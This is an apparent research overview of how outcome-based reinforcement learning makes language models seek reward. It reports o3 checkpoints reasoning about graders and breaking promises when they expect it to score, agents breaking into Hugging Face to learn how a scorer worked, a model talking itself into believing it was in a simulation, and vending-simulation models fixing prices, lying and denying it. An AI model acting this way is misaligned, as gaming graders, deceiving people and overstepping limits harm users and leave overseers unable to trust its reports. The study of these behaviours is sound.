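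Evidence from released models is disputed. A forum essay, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, argues that a model that always seeks reward would be much less useful than the models people use every day, because it would keep trying tricks that work only in training. One reply disagreed, citing Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes released models as often seeking apparent success and barely trying on tasks that are hard to check. Hacker-Opus behaved well when no grader was in view, which shows that both experiences could come from the same model. Good conduct in everyday use is therefore strong evidence only against a model that seeks reward everywhere.

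## What appeared during the training of frontier models

Anthropic deliberately gave Hacker-Opus its exploits, whereas OpenAI has looked for similar behaviour in ordinary training. It used checkpoints (saved versions) of its reasoning model o3 from a period of reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, in which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examine what these checkpoints wrote before they acted. Most of the scenarios came from earlier joint work with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

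### Talk of graders in o3's reasoning

In tabletop games, "metagaming" means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the tests or has not concluded whether it is in training, in a test or at work for a real user.

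During this stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On difficult engineering tests, the figure stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. In a scenario about falsifying a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

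Incentives also affected how often the model remarked on being evaluated. In one scenario, the model learns that scoring above a threshold on a quiz will block its deployment. As training went on, the model made these remarks more often in this scenario, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold blocked deployment. The model also began to search its files for a grader that nobody had mentioned.

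None of this resembled the malice of MacDiarmid's model. The researchers found no sign of a villainous character like o3-mini's "bad boy" persona, and they found no misaligned answers when they ran some of MacDiarmid's tests. They also saw very little successful reward hacking in the training tasks during this period. Rewarded cheating is therefore a poor explanation for the growing interest in graders, unless much of it went unnoticed. A simpler explanation is that working out what a grader will check also helps a model that does the work honestly.

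Metagaming did not reliably make the model behave better or worse. In one scenario, a model fills in a private survey about its future powers and must then give a safety board a copy of its answers. The rate of misaligned actions in that scenario fluctuated but ended close to where it began. In many other scenarios, the rate increased or stayed high. Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a model may guess wrongly about what the test rewards.

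The released version of o3 had gone through safety training as well. Its results differed greatly between scenarios:

| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

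OpenAI can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the second row means the model learned to be honest for good reasons or only stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. In a programming scenario with an impossible task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. It is far rarer in everyday use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies in one sample.

Some critics object to the whole category because a model sees only text and can't tell whether a task's author considers the grading part of the task. They also argue that anyone taking an exam has reason to wonder how it will be marked. This is a fair objection to the label, and it makes any single remark about a grader hard to interpret. But every checkpoint was given the same scenarios, so their ambiguity can't by itself explain why such remarks became more common.

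### Measuring the grader gap

A model can think about its grader without acting on those thoughts, or act on beliefs about the grader that it never writes down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their graders and measured how much the models' behaviour changed. They could not just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

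Their method works like this:

1. The researchers pick a choice of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.
2. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and textbook pages about an imaginary world in which graders give higher marks for double quotes but users prefer single ones. The documents describe only these preferences. They never show an AI model acting on them, which the trained model could simply imitate.
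3. One copy of the model trains on these documents. A second copy trains on documents in which the preferences are swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses double quotes.

The grader gap is the first copy's rate of double quotes minus the second copy's. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Double quotes when the grader prefers them and users don't | Double quotes when users prefer them and the grader doesn't | Grader gap |
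|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Follows users | 25% | 70% | −45 points |
| Keeps its old habit | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with another party's. In preliminary experiments where the documents described only one party's preference, models assumed the other parties shared it, so a model could have adopted the grader's style to please users.

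Højmark and colleagues measured the trend over o3's training in log-odds because differences in percentage points can be misleading when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 58% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while a rise from 90% to 98% multiplies them by more than 5.

The researchers tested four o3 checkpoints on three choices of style. The documents described the styles favoured by OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, as well as by the grader and users. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, then ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

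Later checkpoints might just have learned more from the documents. The small gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model that acted only on the grader's preferences would show small gaps however much it had learned about the other parties' preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the rise. The rise was clear on short Python problems and a task about keeping a promise, but weaker and less certain on ordinary programming exercises and coding tasks that involved a moral dilemma.

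### Honesty that depended on the grader

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its programming task.

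| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate just below the 87% in the table. Learning that the grader wanted the task finished therefore changed its behaviour very little, while learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its promise nearly every time. This is consistent with the model having already assumed it would be judged on finishing the task. A second scenario, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one late.

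The gap between the two conditions is worrying even though the model became honest in one of them. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might conclude that the model valued its promises, when it would have broken them if it had held a different belief about the grader.

Not every measure rose during training. In tests that mention the grader's preference in the prompt or in files, two of the o3 checkpoints acted to suit the grader in 39% and 42% of attempts, so there was little difference between them. One checkpoint was asked by a user for a random odd number. Some stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. (The researchers chose this example because it was striking.)

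### Checks on the measurement

The researchers also tested the gap on models whose aims they already knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gap identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned that way too, and the training may not have fully overcome this.

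Redwood Research supplied two models for a more independent check. Both had learned to cheat on programming tasks through reinforcement learning. The average grader gap was 86 points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original, and 15 points in the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. Redwood had also formed the impression that the gpt-oss model sought reward more strongly than the Kimi model. These figures are for a single choice of style on short Python problems. But the documents never mentioned the cheats that the models had learned, so learning to cheat seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general.

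The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training methods many times before they got reliable results, so a small gap in another model might mean only that the procedure had failed. A large gap doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. It also doesn't show that the model has a goal in the sense used here, because the experiment doesn't test whether the model finds another way to please the grader when the first one fails.

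### Signs of the same behaviour elsewhere

Other models also exploit graders more after reasoning training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. Two closely resemble the faulty Fibonacci test. In both, the model has to solve a programming problem, one of the tests expects a wrong answer, and the model counts as gaming if it submits code that passes them all. In another, a customer-service assistant is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its work, and the paper measures how much more often it leaves out the link when the customer is angry.

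The researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reasoning training. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome training. DeepSeek's R1, which was compared with V3, also learned from imitation and from reward models. Some of the earlier models struggled with the more complicated settings and may have lacked the skill to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell whether the models were repeating tricks that had earned rewards in training or looking for loopholes because of a more general style of reasoning. The answer would help show what kind of goal, if any, the training produced.

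Newer models show related behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. METR judged in an August report that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

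Højmark and colleagues summarise what Anthropic found when it looked for awareness of graders inside its models, as reported in the system cards it publishes with new models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. Claude Fable 5 internally represented training environments that were easier to exploit differently from ones that were harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic weakened the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so it had been using that representation. This doesn't make reward the model's goal, since a good student also uses knowledge of the marking scheme.

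### Strange words in the reasoning

As o3's training went on, some ordinary words took on new meanings in its reasoning. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and more often referred to graders or overseers from outside the scenario. The model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" in five of the scenarios, usually in connection with deception, testing or alignment. OpenAI found these new meanings only after extensive reading by hand, and a search for "grader" would have missed them.

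Observers disagree about whether outcome training causes this drift. The timing suggests that it does, and the reward did not encourage the model to keep its reasoning readable. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is a milder case of the same drift. But the odd words may not improve the score. If o3's algorithm resembles GRPO, training makes every word in a successful attempt more likely, including words that did not contribute to the success, so a mannerism could spread by chance.

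Outcome training also did not need to invent the associations. "Redwood" presumably comes from Redwood Research, which is often mentioned in writing about AI safety. Training may have taken a loose association from human text and made it more frequent and even looser. Developers could test whether the odd words are useful or accidental by training copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks with different random seeds. The words are probably useful if the same ones spread in every copy, and probably accidents if each copy develops its own.

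Either way, unusual vocabulary is weak evidence about goals. A model might call its grader "the watchers" and still want to do honest work.

### Three ways to explain the behaviour

Højmark and colleagues favour the simplest explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models pursue reward. Tracking what a grader rewards raises the score under almost any reward function, so training on many kinds of task should strengthen this tendency. If the explanation is right, a model will adapt when it learns something new about its grader, even about something training never covered. The experiments with quotation marks and promises support that prediction. The explanation also implies that safety training may teach a model what graders of honesty look for without making it value honesty.

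Everyday use is harder to explain on this account. Some people who work with GPT-5.6 Sol every day report that it gives good advice on software design, where there is no answer key to look for. A model that pursued reward in every situation should be looking for a grader in those conversations too.

In *RL creates split personas* (August 2026), Betley proposed that models learn different personas for different contexts. Betley accepts the persona selection model's account of the Assistant but thinks that further reinforcement learning divides this character. Suppose one in ten training tasks rewards the model for rigging a test. Each reward teaches a general lesson, that rigging is acceptable, and a specific one, that it is acceptable in tasks like this one. The other nine tasks undo most of the general lesson, but part of the specific lesson survives because those tasks look different. The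 resulting model behaves well in conversation but cheats in complicated programming environments.

In this account, a persona includes beliefs as well as values. During an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 noted that its next action would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Betley thinks training may have encouraged that conclusion, because a model that decided it was on the real internet would have held back and lost reward. Anthropic reported that its most recent model stopped when it realised that its environment was real. Betley suspects the difference is that this model had less reinforcement learning, and predicts that more reinforcement learning in environments it can exploit will teach it to conclude that it is in a simulation too.

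Betley offers no new experiments and admits that his theory doesn't really explain why models talk more about graders as training goes on. He suggests, with about 30% confidence, that "the grader would want this" gives a well-behaved character a handy excuse for doing something bad. A commenter on his post agreed that this is probably part of the explanation, but added that reasoning about graders also seems to raise rewards when nothing bad is going on, which could be a large part of why training reinforces it. The theory also has trouble explaining the grader gap. Both copies of a model face exactly the same tasks, so the context can't explain why they behave differently unless beliefs about the grader help select the persona. If they do, Betley's account becomes hard to distinguish from the claim that the model is pursuing reward.

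In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noticed that the characters of AI assistants seem to hold together less well even as the models become more capable. nostalgebraist attributes this to leftover habits that presumably earned rewards in training and serve no purpose now. Unlike the pursuit of a reward, such a habit doesn't change in response to new information. After a user convinces a model that they dislike one of its verbal tics, the model can explain exactly why they dislike it and still repeat it in the next sentence.

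An example shows how the three accounts differ. Suppose a coding assistant often reports that a job is finished when part of it is missing:

| Explanation | It learns that graders now penalise this | The same job comes from a colleague in casual conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of reward | It stops | It stops if it doesn't expect a grader |
| Context-dependent personas | It continues while the job looks like training | It stops |
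| Leftover habits | It continues | It continues |

The grader gap is the main problem for an account based only on habits, because a fixed habit would have produced no gap. Hacker-Opus also cheated less when its task description implied that graders would dislike cheating. nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to graders, and uses habits to explain only the models' faults in everyday use. On this view, models recognise when a task looks likely to be scored, and pursue the score mainly in those tasks. In nostalgebraist's own projects, models given a numerical score to improve raised it in ways that didn't serve the project's purpose. The results were much better when models were given the same criteria as guidance, without a score. These are one person's impressions, but anyone could test them.

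Another possibility is that the length of unsupervised work matters more than whether a task looks graded. Training tasks tend to be long and unsupervised, while in most everyday requests a person corrects the model often. Heavy users who leave agents running for hours report more cheating than those who check in often.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving models the same programming tasks as a scored exercise and as a request from a colleague, with and without regular check-ins, and measuring the grader gap in each condition. If models pursue reward everywhere, the gap should stay large in all of them. If it appears only when the tasks are scored, models have learned when to optimize for graders as well as what graders reward.

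## Which goals an automatic check can instil

Developers must build a grader before a model can learn to optimize for it, and for many goals nobody knows how to build one. Outcome-based reinforcement learning can reward a goal only if the grader detects some difference that the goal makes before the episode ends. Training is therefore likely to favour goals whose success developers can check cheaply, quickly and reliably. If this argument is right, developers cannot train a model towards every goal they can describe.

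R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. If checking an attempt takes a second, a hundred computers can check them all in less than a day. If it takes an expert an hour, checking them all takes about 2,650 working years. If the results of an attempt take twenty years to appear, the run would last 208,000 years however many checkers there were, because each step has to wait for the rewards from the one before.

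An unreliable test can still train a model towards the right goal if its errors are random. Suppose a test wrongly rejects 10% of good solutions and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, at random. Good solutions still earn an average reward of 0.9 and bad ones 0.1, so training goes in the right direction, only more slowly. But if the bad solutions that pass all use the same trick, training will teach the model to use it.

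### Tasks with an answer key

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) were the first to call rewards "verifiable". In *Tülu 3*, they chose tasks that were easy to check. Half of their 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers. The other half were requests with a constraint that a short program can verify, such as a required number of paragraphs. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one earned none. They left more complicated checks to future work.

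The smallest Tülu model improved by 1.3 to 3.3 points on all three benchmarks that matched these tasks. Its scores on nine others changed by between −1.7 and +1.0 points, with the largest fall in safety. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the final version of the model partly for its scores on two of the three rewarded benchmarks. Average scores also fell when they weakened the KL penalty, which let the model move further from its starting point.

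Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, generalises this pattern, claiming that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The ideal task has solutions that everyone agrees are good, and a check that takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, closely tracks their quality and can rank them. Developers can also make a task easier to check by doing work beforehand, such as writing an answer key. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the model must be able to start again after each attempt.

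As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He also says that a benchmark without a quick, objective check would struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. His law is about tasks, and a model can become good at a task without caring about it, so the filter argument also needs the assumption that a model's aims come from what its training rewarded.

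### Four aims and their neighbours

| Aim | Can a grader detect success within an episode? | Can a model fake success? | Nearby aim that earns the same reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | Yes, in seconds | Only by interfering with the tests | A high score from any grader |
| Profit in a simulated business | Yes, from the final balance | Hardly, since the simulator keeps the accounts | Profit at the expense of customers and rivals |
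| Honest advice | Only where somebody knows the facts | Yes, by sounding candid | Advice that a judge finds honest |
| Care for a community over decades | No | Yes, by doing well on early signs | A high score on the early signs |

The goal of passing tests gets through an automatic check most easily, but developers usually want working software, which has to handle inputs that no test covers. One forum writer argued that checking becomes hard when there is an adversary, because the check then has to hold against everything the adversary might try. Reward training can produce something like an adversary, since it reinforces whatever passes the check. Developers can respond by accepting only solutions that are easy to check. For example, a developer who asks for a program that eventually stops can reject one if nobody can determine whether it stops, and ask for another.

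An automatic check can partly instil the goal of giving honest advice. Suppose an adviser states a probability p that a treatment will work and receives a reward of 1 − (p − o)², where o is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser who believes the chance is 70% expects a reward of 0.79 for saying so and 0.70 for claiming certainty, and any number other than 70% lowers the expected reward. This kind of reward encourages honesty about confidence, but only if the result arrives before the episode ends. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. He also notes that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Even if every statement is checked, an adviser can mislead with statements that are all true, so developers who want honest advice soon need a judge.

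Care for a community meets almost none of the conditions. People disagree about what a flourishing community is, the results take decades, and nobody can reset a town and try again. A simulator could run through those decades in an hour, but its designers would have to decide how the simulated residents react and how to score their lives, and the model would be rewarded for satisfying that scoring rule. A base model has read about people who devoted their lives to a place, so it may have some of this motive before it receives any reward. By the KL formula, outcome training doesn't change such a motive if it has no effect on the score, and weakens it if it lowers the score.

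### Price-fixing in a vending machine business

Profit looks like a safer target because an account balance is hard to dispute. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

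Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, compared with about $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to the magazine Inc. It also lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. In one case it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to give it. In a version where several models run competing machines at one location, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that the model congratulated itself ("My pricing coordination worked!"), sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation.

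The score was accurate, since the money was in the account. Suppose a developer trained a model on this simulation, and the model formed a cartel in two of eight attempts and ended both with more money than in the other six, which all did equally well. GRPO would give each cartel attempt an advantage of +1.73, the same as the rigged answers to the Fibonacci test. A fine for collusion would help, but it would also make undetected collusion the best strategy.

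Vending-Bench is a test, not a training run, so it doesn't show where Opus 4.6 got this behaviour. The instructions also make the behaviour harder to interpret, because the model may have treated the simulated year as a game, and a decent person may bluff in a board game. Some forum writers reply that a model with its own ethical standards should keep to them whatever the instructions say, and that GPT-5.5 behaved much better on the benchmark than Claude Opus 4.7.

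Conduct varied across later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and had dropped the other tactics. It also earned less, but better conduct may not be the reason, because at its highest effort setting the model reasoned at such length that it had to compress its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints. Whatever training took place between these models did not reliably remove the behaviour.

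### Written criteria and model judges

A developer who can't write a program to recognise good advice can still describe it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate checklist for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with 7.5 criteria on average. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, then scored a Qwen model's answers. If c_j is 1 when an answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

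r = Σ w_j · c_j / Σ w_j

With a single criterion, "the answer matches the key", this is an ordinary verifiable reward.

In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The checklist's weights in training total 5.3: 1.0 for each of two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending about 150), 0.7 for each of three important ones, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a warning about overcorrection. A bad answer that just says "about 150" scores 1.0/5.3, or 19%. A dangerous answer that applies the formula, cites the patient's data correctly and recommends all 780 units scores 1.7/5.3, or 32%.

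A complete answer would beat both, so this matters mainly when the model can't yet write one. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole checklist and having it give an overall score, which worked better. A judge trained on a lot of medical text may recognise that a dangerous dose outweighs tidy working, which a fixed sum can't do. This brings human concepts such as "dangerous" back into the reward, even though no person grades the answer.

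On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on the judge's plain 1–10 ratings. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A 7% relative gain on a multiple-choice science test is smaller but more convincing, because the scoring hardly depends on a judge's judgement.

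| Reward in a separate HealthBench experiment | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's plain rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |
| Checklist written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest checklists significantly beat ratings against a reference answer, but the difference here is 0.3 points. Most of the benefit seems to depend on the reference answer, which supplies the expert knowledge. Checklists that were the same for every question did worse than specific ones. In another comparison, warnings about likely mistakes made no difference (37.2% with or without them), perhaps because a model has trouble guessing which mistakes another model will make.

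Errors enter the same way. A chemistry question in the dataset asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and its checklist gives credit for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility. A model that honestly said immulcifiers don't exist might lose marks.

Rubrics have spread since then. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also cites work that got better results by using automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions than by using either alone. By contrast, Lambert and colleagues used two graders on the same problems, adding a reward model's score to the automatic check, and the results got noisier and worse.

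In OpenAI's experiment with rewards for good conduct, a model rewarded only on health conversations also cheated less at programming. This suggests that training on such criteria can improve behaviour the criteria don't cover. But a judge can only reward the honesty it can recognise.

### Does each kind of reward have its own kind of misalignment?

Byrnes made a bolder proposal in 2026, that each training signal produces a recognisable kind of bad behaviour:

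| Training signal | Bad behaviour | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Any human vice, such as jealousy or spite | The Bing chatbot of 2023 |
| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o |
| Automatic checks | Ruthless pursuit of the literal target, like a genie granting a wish | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Model judges | Trickery, such as overselling poor work | Released models that seek apparent success |

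He means behaviour and takes no position on deeper motives. He says he relies on other people's reports because he doesn't use language models heavily. Because developers now mix automatic checks with model judges, he expects a model to guess which one it faces and act like a genie or a trickster accordingly.

Commenters found several gaps in Byrnes's argument. Bing behaved much worse than other chatbots of its time, which imitation alone doesn't explain. People who grade long transcripts against written criteria do nearly the same job as a model judge, so flattery and trickery may be the same behaviour aimed at different graders. Byrnes agreed that they overlap but thinks that what wins over a person doesn't always win over a model. He also accepts that a model trained to imitate a ruthless model's attempts can become ruthless itself. This is a large concession, because it means the source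 of the data matters as much as the training method.

Opus 4.6's vending business is hard to classify under the scheme. The cartel looks like a genie maximising a balance, and the lies about refunds look like trickery. Both also look like greed, which the model could have learned from the many greedy shopkeepers in human text. If one episode fits three of the four kinds, an observer can't work back from behaviour to the reward that caused it. The table is more useful as a list of what to check for when a developer increases one kind of training.

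Another commenter argued that three of the rows describe the same case, in which an evaluator stands in for what developers want, and asked what happens when two evaluators grade the same task. Using both tests and a judge would catch the genie, whose exploit passes the tests but looks absurd to the judge, and the trickster, whose report impresses the judge but whose code fails the tests. An AI could still satisfy both evaluators without doing what the developers want.

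How common the survivors are depends on how hard the task is. Suppose each grader accepts every good solution and 10% of bad ones, and that training removes whatever fails and keeps the rest in the same proportions, as in the idealised result of Shenfeld and colleagues. The share of bad solutions after training is then:

| Good solutions before training | One grader | Two graders with independent errors | Two graders that miss the same things |
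|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 91% |

A second grader helps a lot if it fails in different places from the first, but not at all if it has the same blind spots. On hard tasks, half of what the model learns to do can be wrong even when the graders fail in different places. Redwood Research describes models that do worst where work is hard to check, which fits this result but also fits Byrnes's account. The commenter suggested looking only at tasks that both kinds of grader score. If the failures on those tasks are a mixture of genie and trickster behaviour, models are switching between the two. If they consistently satisfy both graders, training with both has selected for something new.

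### What gets past the filter

Strange goals can be easy to check automatically. "Write code whose length in characters is a prime number" can be checked instantly and leaves no room for dispute. Wei's own example of an ideal target is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. Caring for one's neighbours is among the most ordinary human aims, but it can't be checked this way. Practical orthogonality may therefore be roughly true of goals that can be checked quickly and false, for this kind of training, of many goals that people actually have.

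Models also learn from things other than a grader's rewards. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of this and received no reward for it. In a similar experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model on text saying that it adds certain annotations to its code only during evaluations, and the model then added them when it believed it was being evaluated. Answering in German is a habit, not a goal, but a developer could try to instil a motive in the same way, by training a model on documents about an assistant that cares for a community. It is not yet known whether that motive would survive heavy outcome training.

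Training in episodes also doesn't strictly limit a model to goals that end with the episode. If a longer-term goal leads to the same behaviour within each episode as a goal confined to it, training neither rewards nor removes the longer-term goal. Episodes are getting longer, too. A model that manages a simulated year has to plan months ahead, and it may carry that habit into work with no end date.

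Memory that lasts from one episode to the next can also lead to longer-term goals. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents left messages that other agents could read. One commenter on Byrnes's post believes that these messages turned the short-term aim of solving the task at hand into a project that continued across attempts. Others in the discussion were unsure how much of the behaviour came from the messages rather than earlier training. Developers could test this by running the same agents with and without access to one another's notes and checking whether the longer project appears in both cases.
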